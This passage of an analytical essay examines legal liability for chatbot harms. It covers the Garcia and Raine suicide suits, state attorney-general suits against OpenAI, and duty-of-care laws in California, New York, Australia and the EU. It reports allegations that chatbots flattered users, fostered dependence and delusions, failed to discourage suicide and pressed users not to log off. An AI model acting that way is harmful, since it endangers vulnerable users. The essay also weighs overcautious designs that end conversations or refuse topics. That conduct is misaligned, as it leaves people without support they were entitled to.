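| Design defect | Reduce the damages, through comparative fault | Make a defective design acceptable |
| Suicide as an independent cause | Defeat the claim in some courts if he could control the act | Protect a company that caused the loss of control |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

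Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), her main allegation was that the personalised conversations contributed to his decision to end his life.

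The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment bars claims over harmful speech, and that courts had thrown out similar suits about music, films and video games. It also argued that product liability law did not apply because its app was a service, and that Garcia had identified no legal duty. None of these arguments depended on whether the boy had chosen to run a risk.

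In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she made no finding that the app had caused the death. According to Rinkerman, Conway separated the app from the ideas it conveyed. In an earlier case, a mother said the game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its ideas. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app. She also refused to dismiss claims against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying technology for the chatbot and helping to build it.

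The ruling on warnings shows that a parent's choice may matter when the user is a child. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway accepted this as a sufficient basis for the claim. A company could not answer that claim merely by showing that a 14-year-old wanted to keep talking.

In July 2025, Conway refused to let the company appeal early. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 but did not disclose most of its terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and the case produced no appeal ruling that other courts would have to follow.

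### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that he began using ChatGPT for geometry, chemistry and Spanish and was confiding in it within months. They say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

The family makes claims in both negligence and strict liability. Its lawyers allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. They also say that OpenAI had loosened its rules on discussing suicide, while ChatGPT still refused some requests that would infringe copyright, and they cite those refusals as evidence that a safer design was possible. They base the duty to warn on the argument that a family would not expect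 a homework tool to encourage dependence.

OpenAI denied responsibility. Its lawyers, quoted by Futurism, attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that they relied on terms of service that forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, they also said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

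A use can be foreseeable even if it is unauthorised. OpenAI's ban on seeking advice about self-harm and its software for detecting such messages both suggest that it expected some users to try. The claim that Adam deliberately evaded the safeguards is a stronger defence, because a jury might think he shared the blame. But jurors would normally compare him with a careful 16-year-old rather than a careful adult, and would want to know how easy the safeguards were to evade.

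The 100 referrals to help may show that OpenAI took some care, but they are not warnings about ChatGPT. A distressed teenager can learn from a helpline number where to get help without learning that the program he is confiding in might make him worse. The referrals therefore give him little of the knowledge that assumption of risk requires.

OpenAI also cited a clause under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. California courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses against claims of gross negligence, and a manufacturer usually cannot use one to escape strict liability for injuring people. Minors can also cancel most contracts. The clause might matter more if an adult sued over ordinary carelessness, though a general reference to risk hardly describes the risk of delusion.

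The parties may have a simpler dispute about causation. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances" and that the family had quoted his chats selectively. If a jury concluded that he would have died even if he had not used ChatGPT, it would not need to decide how freely he had used it.

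On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined Raine's case with eleven others, including Irwin's, Brooks's and Madden's. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) paused them until a single judge could take over. OpenAI had supported the move and Raine's father had opposed it. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether Adam had misused it, and OpenAI's misuse defence still appears untested. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) expected three new suits to join the proceeding.

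### Adults who chose to use ChatGPT

The defence based on choice should be strongest when the user was an adult. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports on seven cases filed in California that November. Families brought four of them after a death, and Irwin, Brooks and Madden brought the other three for themselves. In one family suit, the parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

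Irwin had a legal right to discuss physics with ChatGPT, but his lawyers say he did not know that doing so could make him lose his sanity. If that is true, the assumption of risk defence fails, because it requires that he knew of the risk. If they are right that an update made ChatGPT more likely to flatter him, OpenAI may also have added to the risk he started with, as a ski resort does when it neglects a tow rope.

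Comparative fault would be a better argument for OpenAI. A jury might ask why Irwin did not stop after a few hundred messages, or listen to anyone who doubted his discovery. His lawyers could answer that by then he was too ill to judge. Courts normally expect a mentally ill adult to be as careful as anybody else, although some relax the standard when that adult is the one injured. Reducing his damages for failing to notice a delusion would be odd if the product had caused the delusion. His conduct in April 2025, before he became seriously ill, might fairly count for more.

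A user's vulnerability is not in itself a fault. Under an old rule, someone who carelessly knocks over a man with brittle bones must pay for the fracture, even if a stronger man would only have been bruised. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He may have known about his illness for years without knowing how a chatbot would respond to it.

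In the cases about adults who died, OpenAI could rely on the older rule about suicide. It could also cite a 1988 decision in which California's Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no legal duty to prevent the suicide of a 24-year-old they had advised. Like the counsellors, a chatbot company does not have custody of the person. The families can reply that they accuse OpenAI of making matters worse, rather than of failing to rescue someone. Under the 1960 test, evidence that the person had lost the power to control what he did would also help them. The argument therefore still depends on whether the final act was voluntary, which a transcript alone may not settle.

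An adult who had read about the breakdowns before he started using ChatGPT might have a harder case than Irwin. But for assumption of risk to apply, he would still need to have understood the danger of roughly the kind of harm he suffered. A healthy man would not learn from reading about a teenager's suicide, for example, that he might come to believe he can speak to the dead.

A user's choice to use a chatbot is no defence when the person harmed never used it. In a federal case in Florida, Vandana Joshi alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University that killed Tiru Chabba. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence concerns foresight and duty, and nobody could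 plausibly argue that Chabba accepted the risk.

### The attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

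The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe without good grounds while it was harming people. They accuse it of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, failing to discourage suicide and violence, and using flattery and imitated emotion to build dependence. They are suing under consumer protection laws and want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

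Assumption of risk fits these cases poorly because the state is the one suing, and it accepted no risk. If users were deceived as alleged, their decision to use ChatGPT would also be poor evidence that they accepted the danger. States can often win penalties for misleading statements without proving that a particular person relied on them or was hurt, so they may avoid the hardest question in Irwin's case, whether ChatGPT caused his breakdown. But they would have to show that the statements were misleading, and a company can describe its safeguards truthfully even if they sometimes fail.

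### Free speech and the choice to listen

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, objects to the suits by adults. FIRE argues in *The case for treating adults as adults* that a chatbot is a tool for expression, like the printing press. A person decides what to ask, which replies to keep and what to do with them. Courts have long refused to hold musicians and broadcasters liable for the psychological effects of their work on people who choose to engage with it, even when harm seemed foreseeable. FIRE fears that if the suits succeed, companies will have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, and will treat every adult as if they were "on suicide watch".

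The argument is strongest when a plaintiff objects to an idea. A novelist might want to discuss a character's suicide with a chatbot, and a philosophy student might ask whether life has meaning. If either conversation could lead to a large damages award, a company might forbid the subject altogether, even for users whom the discussion would not harm.

But choosing to hear speech differs from accepting every effect of the product that delivers it. A song, like Goethe's novel, is the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot company may be able to detect one user's distress and change the replies. In Garcia, Conway allowed claims about defects in an app to continue without treating the app's ideas as a product. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), she also rejected the company's First Amendment argument. That early ruling did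 not finally settle whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

Courts have also sometimes held speakers liable. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered cash to the first listener to catch up with a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station. The case is only a partial answer to FIRE, though, because the driver who died had not chosen to take part in the contest.

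The distinction between design and ideas is harder to apply to flattery. OpenAI can change how often ChatGPT agrees with people, which looks like a design decision, but users encounter the result only as words. A court could more safely require an age check, a test before release or a limit on what the program remembers than tell a company which opinions its chatbot may endorse. FIRE's objection is weaker against those requirements, and has hardly any force against a claim that the company lied about safety.

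Negligence law also requires less than FIRE fears. A company must take reasonable care, but it does not have to remove every sentence that could disturb somebody. A jury may still misjudge what was reasonable, and a company that expects such mistakes may censor more than the law requires.

### Whether liability makes chatbots less helpful

Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that companies afraid of being sued will protect themselves in ways that harm their users. A chatbot might refer users to 988, the American crisis line, at the first hint of sadness, or end the conversation. Some people would feel ashamed or rejected and stop talking about their problems. Companies might also invest less in detecting suicidal users, because better detection would give plaintiffs more evidence of what the companies knew.

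As evidence that chatbots help, Miers and Yeh cite a survey of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. These are users' own reports, so they do not show how these users would have fared without a chatbot. But nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment, and without a chatbot some of them may talk to no one.

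Liability could lead a company to choose a worse chatbot design. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people tell a chatbot they feel hopeless. If it keeps talking, it helps 1,000 of them and contributes to one death. If it gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation, it helps 200 and contributes to two deaths, but the victims' last messages are short and nobody connects the deaths with the chatbot. The company faces a lawsuit only over the first design, even though the second helps fewer people and contributes to more deaths.

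In the Raine case, Edelson PC argues that a reasonable company would have built in automatic shutdowns and referrals to real help for conversations about suicide. Miers and Yeh expect such shutdowns to do harm. The firm also reproduces an October 2025 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He conceded that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without such problems, and said OpenAI would relax the restrictions under a principle of treating adults like adults.

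One reply is that courts can also weigh a design's benefits. Under California's second test for a defective design, OpenAI could present evidence that staying in a conversation helps more people than ending it. It could also show that it trained the model to respond carefully and tested the results. Writing about children, Nonnecke (2026) similarly argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that a duty of care demands only reasonable steps. She adds that safety rules did not destroy the car industry, and that safety ratings led manufacturers to compete on safety.

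That reply is good but incomplete. A jury sees the family of the person who died, not the thousand people who felt better. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) also points out that a company that eventually wins can still face costly demands for its internal tests and risk assessments. Cars are an imperfect comparison because, unlike a seat belt, a chatbot's safeguards may make users less willing to talk about their troubles.

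Still, the evidence does not show that lawsuits stop companies from improving. Carrier Management reports that after the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit teenagers' use and receive alerts about possible distress. Two months after the suit, OpenAI also announced large gains on its test of difficult mental health conversations. The timing does not prove that the suit caused either change, and some of the work probably began earlier.

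Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider legal shields like Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A complete shield would remove companies' reason to shut conversations down, but it would also protect a company that knew its chatbot was reinforcing delusions and did nothing. A narrower shield could protect a company that had tested its chatbot's replies with clinicians and corrected the failures it found. The chatbot could then keep talking to a despairing adult without the company risking a lawsuit each time, while someone in Irwin's position could still sue a company that had ignored its own test results.

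## What duty-of-care laws assume about users' choices

A legislature writes rules in advance for millions of people, so it can't examine what each user knew and decided, as a court can after an injury. It must decide how far to rely on users' choices in general. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable rules for chatbots between August and November 2025, and more have followed. Some of these rules barely restrict adults' choices, while under others a company may have to pay for harm even if the user chose freely and the company was careful.

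The rules are easier to compare when applied to an imaginary user. Suppose a 40-year-old accountant starts using a chatbot for help with spreadsheets. A year later she talks to it for four hours every evening, has stopped seeing her friends, and has twice tried and failed to cut down. She knows it is a machine. She is not suicidal or deluded, and she is good at her job. Her case is hard for lawmakers because she is a competent adult who opens the app herself, yet she is worse off.

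### Disclosure and crisis protocols

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. If a reasonable person might mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the company must tell users that it is not human. The company must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and for referring users with suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

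New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol. All users receive its notices at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Fraser and colleagues describe both laws as letting victims sue, but New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

The two laws also differ in which products they cover. New York's definition excludes tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California's excludes only those "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's SB 243 appears to cover ChatGPT, but that New York's law may not. That could matter a great deal to someone like the accountant, who came for help with spreadsheets, because a definition based on marketing can miss people whose use changes after they sign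 up.

Rules of this kind make sense if adults who are not suicidal can look after themselves once they know they are talking to a machine. But most users already know this, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who built a simple chatbot called Eliza in the 1960s, noticed that people responded to it socially anyway. Fraser and colleagues point out that users can become deeply involved with a chatbot while fully aware that it is not human, much as people cry at films. They think notices that a chatbot is not human are easy to provide and worth having, but not enough. The notices would be most useful to someone like Mr Wongbandue, whose AI companion kept telling him it was a real person.

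In New York the accountant would see two notices an evening, both with information she already has. In California she might see none. Neither state requires a warning about dependence, which is the risk she faces. The crisis protocols would not help her either, because she is not suicidal. They would probably have done little for Irwin while he was only convinced that he could travel faster than light.

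California's annual reports will not reveal many such cases because they count crisis referrals. Fraser and colleagues suggest that coroners also record when a chatbot was involved in a suicide. That would improve the count of deaths, but neither set of figures would include the accountant's case.

### Stricter rules for minors

Lawmakers rely much less on children's choices. Under SB 243, if a company knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the child or encouraging sexual conduct.

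New York added a broader law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) mentions that the New York law prohibits twelve categories of unsafe features for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

The rule about unchecked ages affects adults too, so the accountant would get the restricted version until she proved her age. This makes the safer version the default, which a soft paternalist might welcome, but an age check shows only that she is an adult, not that she understands the risk. She would also probably complete it in her first week, when she still wanted help with spreadsheets.

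Australia's industry code for websites and AI services, which predates the country's new duty of care, bases its age-check requirements on how dangerous a product is. As Fraser and colleagues explain, companies must assess how likely their systems are to produce pornography, self-harm material or instructions for violence. Companies with high-risk systems must check users' ages, while those with medium-risk systems can either check ages or make harmful replies less likely. The code also applies to sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, and penalties reach A$49.9 million.

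Age is a rough guide to whether someone can make a sensible decision about a chatbot. Fraser and colleagues support age limits but argue that vulnerability also depends on mental health, isolation and access to support, all of which can change. The accountant was not especially vulnerable when she opened her account. She became more vulnerable as she lost touch with her friends, which an age limit would not take into account.

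Still, an age limit is easier to apply, because a company needs to know only a user's age, whereas to identify lonely or dependent adults it would have to draw conclusions from their private conversations. OpenAI already looks for signs of distress and emotional reliance. Some adults would welcome that, but others would find it more intrusive than any age check.

### Australia's digital duty of care

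Australia now has a general duty of care that covers adults and children. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). The government needed the Greens' votes because the opposition Coalition was against the bill, and in return the Greens obtained higher penalties and a right for individuals and groups to sue. Companies can now be fined A$109 million or 5% of global revenue. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* confirms that the law covers AI chatbot providers.

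Nobody can use the law yet. Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026) reports that the duty and the right to sue both start twelve months after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into an Act.

The government's September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), shows how the duty is meant to work. A company had to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". To decide what was reasonably practicable, it had to weigh all relevant matters, including:

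- how likely the harm was and how bad it could be;
- what the company knew, or should have known, about the risk and ways to reduce it;
- whether suitable safeguards were available;
- what they would cost, and how they would affect privacy.

The list did not include the user's willingness to run the risk, just as the British coal-mine test does not include the miner's willingness. A company could still argue that the user's willingness was relevant. The draft did give consent a role in one place, by exempting lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults". A chatbot is not an adult, so the accountant's conversations would presumably not qualify.

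The draft also protected adults from far fewer harms than it did children. It covered "seriously harmful" material and conduct, such as encouragement of suicide, self-harm, terrorism, crime or illegal drug use, for users of all ages, but covered harms caused by a product's design features only for children. The harms listed for adults did not include delusion or dependence. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses this difference in a section on "differential standards for children and adults".

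In October, Australia's House of Representatives added dependence to the harms from which companies must protect children. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that the clause covers chatbots that imitate emotional intimacy and encourage "a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships". A chatbot must do both to be covered, so a friendly homework tutor would be allowed. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

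This clause closely describes the accountant's situation, except that she is 40. If she were 17, her wish to keep talking would not excuse the company. One defence of treating adults differently is that a child is still learning how friendship works, while an adult may know what she is giving up and prefer the chatbot anyway. That defence is weaker for an adult who has tried to cut down and failed.

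She might be protected in other ways. *Called It* reports that, according to the communications department, services must also ensure their own features do not cause harm. If that duty covers adults, a chatbot that pleads with her not to log off could breach it.

Risk assessments might help too. The September draft required companies to identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks", say who might be affected, and take effective measures in response. A company that identified dependence among adults as a risk might have to address it. Its lawyers could argue that the measures only have to serve the main duty, which for adults is limited to the listed material, and a court would have to decide.

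The draft also required a company to carry out an assessment before any change that could create new risks. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) describes similar requirements in the law that Parliament passed. An update that made a chatbot more flattering, like the one Irwin's lawyers blame, would be an obvious candidate for assessment. The assessment would not depend on whether users had agreed to the change, which is sensible because they usually hear about it afterwards, if at all.

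The right to sue matters because the original bill gave injured people no dedicated route to compensation, as the law lecturer Tina Popa explains in So (2026), *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. Winning will not be easy. Called It reports that a claimant must show that the company failed in its duty and that the failure substantially contributed to the harm. One bad conversation does not prove a breach. Courts can award damages for emotional distress, order a company to change its conduct, or make it apologise.

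Claimants have until their 21st birthday or six years after the harm, whichever is later, to bring a claim. Someone harmed at 13 would have eight years, and the accountant would have six. She might need that long, since it could take her a long time to realise that the evenings with the chatbot had harmed her.

Anika Wells, the communications minister, compared the law to compulsory seat belts. It is more like the rule that carmakers must fit seat belts than the rule that drivers must wear them, because it requires a company to make its chatbot safer but doesn't make it an offence for a user to talk to the chatbot all night.

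### Strict liability

New Jersey's A5607, a bill in the state Assembly, would make chatbot companies strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm to users even if they had taken reasonable care. In Australia, a company that took every reasonably practicable precaution has met its duty, and a user who is hurt anyway bears the loss.

Suppose a chatbot has a million subscribers. Despite every reasonable precaution, it causes 20 of them to have breakdowns each year, at a cost of $300,000 each. If the company owes only reasonable care, those 20 people bear the total cost of $6 million. If it is strictly liable and they can prove what caused their breakdowns, the company pays the $6 million and can recover it by charging each subscriber $6 more a year, in effect selling them insurance along with the chatbot.

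Making the company liable for psychological harm leaves the choice to use a chatbot with the user but shifts the cost of harm to the company. A liberal might prefer this to a ban or a nightly limit. It would also suit risks that nobody can yet estimate, because neither the user nor the regulator has to know the odds in advance. The company would have a reason to estimate them, since it would pay for each breakdown it failed to prevent.

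Users' choices can still matter under strict liability. A company can't defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, but it may still be able to argue that the user misused the chatbot or was at fault. The claimant must also prove that the chatbot caused the harm and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. The accountant could probably claim for diagnosed depression, but she would find it harder to put a price on friendships that faded while she was online.

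Miers and Yeh fear that liability discourages useful support. Their concern applies more strongly here than to negligence, because a company would have to pay even if its chatbot had responded carefully to a despairing man.

The European Union is about to apply a milder form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it allows compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The injured person must still show that the product was defective, but a defect can come from an update under the company's control. Courts can reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault. A company can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, except in countries that drop this defence. The defence could protect companies in cases involving a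 new kind of delusion, although it should become less useful as more cases come to light.

### Other British and European rules

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It mainly covers search engines and services where users share material with each other, so a chatbot that only talks to one person and does not search the web can fall outside most of it. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots, but that change would not help the accountant, because her conversations are legal.

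The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. It also prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. This prohibition applies if the techniques lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also prohibits exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Fines for these prohibited practices reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

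This prohibition on manipulation protects adults as well as children, but it would be hard to apply to the accountant. A message that keeps her talking for another minute is manipulative but does not cause significant harm, so she would have to show that many such messages together had changed how she lived. The prohibition would not apply if she became dependent on a pleasant chatbot that never manipulated her.

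| Rule | Would it help the accountant? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Hardly, since she knows it is a machine and is not suicidal | In force |
| New York's companion law | It would give her two reminders an evening, if it covers her chatbot | In force |
| New York's S9051B | Only until she proves her age | Signed in October 2026 |
| Australia's duty of care | Possibly, if harmful design features count for adults | Passed, not yet in effect |
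| New Jersey's A5607 | If she can prove that the chatbot caused a harm the law compensates | Bill |
| EU ban on manipulation | If manipulation caused her significant harm | In force |

### The case for an open-ended duty

Fraser and colleagues argue that rules that list specific harms will keep failing to protect people like her. A regulator can prohibit replies that encourage suicide, but dependence can build up over months of conversations in which no single reply is harmful.

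They see the company's power over the relationship as the bigger problem. The company decides how warm the chatbot is, what it remembers and when it changes, and profits as users come to rely on the chatbot. The harm from distress and isolation falls on users, families and public services, much as the harm from pollution falls on a factory's neighbours. The law often imposes heavier obligations on anyone who benefits from other people's reliance. They therefore propose a general duty on companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests.

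Under the broad duty of care that Fraser and colleagues propose, specific rules would remain, but obeying them would not be enough to prove that a company had met its duty. They say Britain set out to create such a duty but ended up with fairly specific rules that protect compliant companies from liability. Companies elsewhere will want similar rules because they need to know what they might be liable for. To address this, Fraser and colleagues would have regulators and industry jointly keep guidance up to date, and would limit the duty with established legal ideas such as reasonableness. They leave the details for later work.

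The three researchers see some of what they want in OpenAI's voluntary rules, under which its models should respect users' relationships with other people and respond to signs of emotional reliance. But users cannot enforce those rules, and outsiders can hardly check how well they work. Australia's code has stronger enforcement but few measures on relationships. The researchers disclose that one of them, Raffaele Ciriello, has an honorary advisory role with the Australian regulator.

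The argument about power is convincing for people who find it hard to leave. When OpenAI and Replika made their chatbots less emotionally engaging, partly to protect users, some users reported grief. They had chosen a particular companion, and the company could change it without asking them. The argument is weaker for the many people who could readily stop using ChatGPT. Most people who were paid to stop using it for two weeks did so.

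An open-ended duty would cover the accountant most clearly, because dependence among adults is now foreseeable. The company's obligations are less clear. If "best interests" means a regulator's view of how she should spend her evenings, the duty could become hard paternalism carried out by a company. If it means that the company may not plead with her to stay, hide what it knows about dependence, or discourage her from seeing friends, the duty would restrict only the company. Fraser and colleagues warn against treating users as ill and note that chatbots often complement human relationships, so the narrower meaning fits their evidence better.

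### The objection to broad duties

Before the Australian bill passed, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that promotes innovation, set out its objections in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (Johnson and Ambrose, 2026). ITIF prefers transparency, safeguards aimed at specific harms, and parental control.

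Critics of a digital duty of care argue that it is vague and that no existing case law defines it. They single out a clause that covered anything else that "may cause serious harm to children". A company unsure of its obligations, they argue, might remove useful material about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality, for adults as well as children. They also object that companies would be deciding what suits a particular child, when children mature at different rates and their parents know them better. ITIF also opposes letting individuals sue, because it expects frivolous cases.

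The warning about vagueness applies even more strongly to a duty to act in users' best interests. A company could comply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings, and the people helped by those conversations would lose them. Johnson and Ambrose concede that because the Australian bill names steps companies must take, it is more precise than some versions of the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed American law.

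Parental control is no use to a 40-year-old. Nor does it help much when a parent believes the chatbot is only for homework.

Johnson and Ambrose also say that there is very little research on the harm from particular design features, and that rules against those features punish companies for making products engaging and convenient. They mean features such as endless feeds and recommendation algorithms. The chatbot experiments on manipulative goodbyes and warmer personalities already provide some evidence that people do not always stay because they like the product.

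That evidence could support the kind of targeted rules ITIF prefers. A legislature could prohibit chatbots from using guilt or suspense to keep users from leaving, and require companies to show users how their hours of use have changed since they signed up. The accountant could then see her own trend and log off without being pressured to stay. Both rules are much clearer than a duty to act in her best interests, and neither requires anyone to judge her friendships. But a company could follow them and find another way to keep her talking. A general duty would cover that new method from the start, while lawmakers relying on targeted rules might need years to notice and prohibit it.

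## How strict the duty should be when use is partly voluntary

Under either a general duty or a list of targeted rules, someone has to decide how much safety is enough. Regulators of factories, power stations and betting sites have made such decisions for decades. Some allow more danger for people who have a choice, but the difference is far smaller than a thousandfold.

### A factor of about ten

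The clearest figures come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE treats a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year as the most that any substantial group of workers should normally face. For the general public, who may have to bear a hazard for society's benefit without choosing it, the limit is ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000.

HSE considers a risk of 1 in a million a year very low for both workers and the public, and it seldom asks for further precautions below that level.

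British radiation limits have a similar ratio. Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, gives the annual limit as 20 millisieverts for an employee and 1 for a member of the public, a ratio of 20. Before 2000 the limits were 50 and 5, a ratio of 10.

Neither ratio measures the effect of choice alone. Workers are adults, are paid to take the risk and usually receive training, while the public includes babies and people who are already ill. These differences all favour a higher limit for workers, so choice alone probably accounts for less than a factor of ten.

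Allowing a thousand times more risk for voluntary activities would have absurd results. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr recommended an upper limit on the risk of death from nuclear power of about 1 in 10,000 per person a year, the same as HSE's limit for the public. Multiplying that limit by a thousand would allow a voluntary activity to kill one in ten participants every year.

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British farming, forestry and related work was 1 in 12,984, about one-thirteenth of the limit for workers. Employers must also reduce risks to workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, however far below the limit those risks already are. A worker's choice therefore raises the limit but does not excuse the employer from fitting a cheap guard to a machine.

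Regulators have sometimes been strict about chosen activities even when few people had died. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Such activities had historically carried a low risk, and Britain normally reserved licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants. Yet in 1996 it began requiring licences for companies offering certain adventure activities to young people. The Health and Safety Executive says this is because society expects a very high standard of care from such companies.

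Product recalls can also follow a small number of deaths. In 2021 the exercise company Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills after the death of a six-year-old and dozens of other reported accidents. In both cases, though, investigators could see how the deaths had happened. With chatbots the cause is often in dispute, so these precedents support early caution more than withdrawing a product.

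### What gambling companies owe their customers

Gambling resembles chatbot use more closely than factory work does. Adults choose to gamble, most come to no serious harm, and some find it very hard to stop. An online betting company can also see everything a customer does on its site. *Limit-setting in online gambling*, a review of European policies, calls this ability to track behaviour a key benefit for consumer protection. According to *Mandatory verses voluntary self-tests for new online casino customers*, eleven European countries have written a duty of care for gambling into law.

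In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* currently requires online gambling operators to watch for signs of harm, including how much time and money a customer spends, from the moment the customer opens an account. Operators must respond to these signs, starting with mild measures where those are enough and ending the relationship where necessary. They must also stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm, and check whether their actions worked.

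The Gambling Commission is adding financial checks for heavy spenders. Once fully in force, they will apply to customers aged 25 or over who deposit more than £1,000 net in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days (Gambling Commission, *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026). The thresholds for younger adults are £750 and £2,000. The first stage will cover only the largest operators and, for most customers, deposits above £5,000 in a day. During the early stages, the regulator will not punish operators for failing to act on a result. The start date was still undecided in mid-November 2026 (Tupikova, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*, 2026).

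Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, answers the objection that nobody checks people's finances when they buy a car or clothes. She replies that Parliament regulates gambling partly because its products can cause harm, and that a pilot found heavy spenders more likely to be in financial difficulty. The system still gives some weight to choice, since fewer than 3% of accounts would need a check and everyone else could gamble without the company looking at their credit records.

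Other British rules change the product. Since spring 2025, Britain has limited stakes on online slot machines to £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026). The UK government's *Government response to consultation on proposals* justifies the limit by citing "product-driven risk", meaning that the game's design contributes to the harm.

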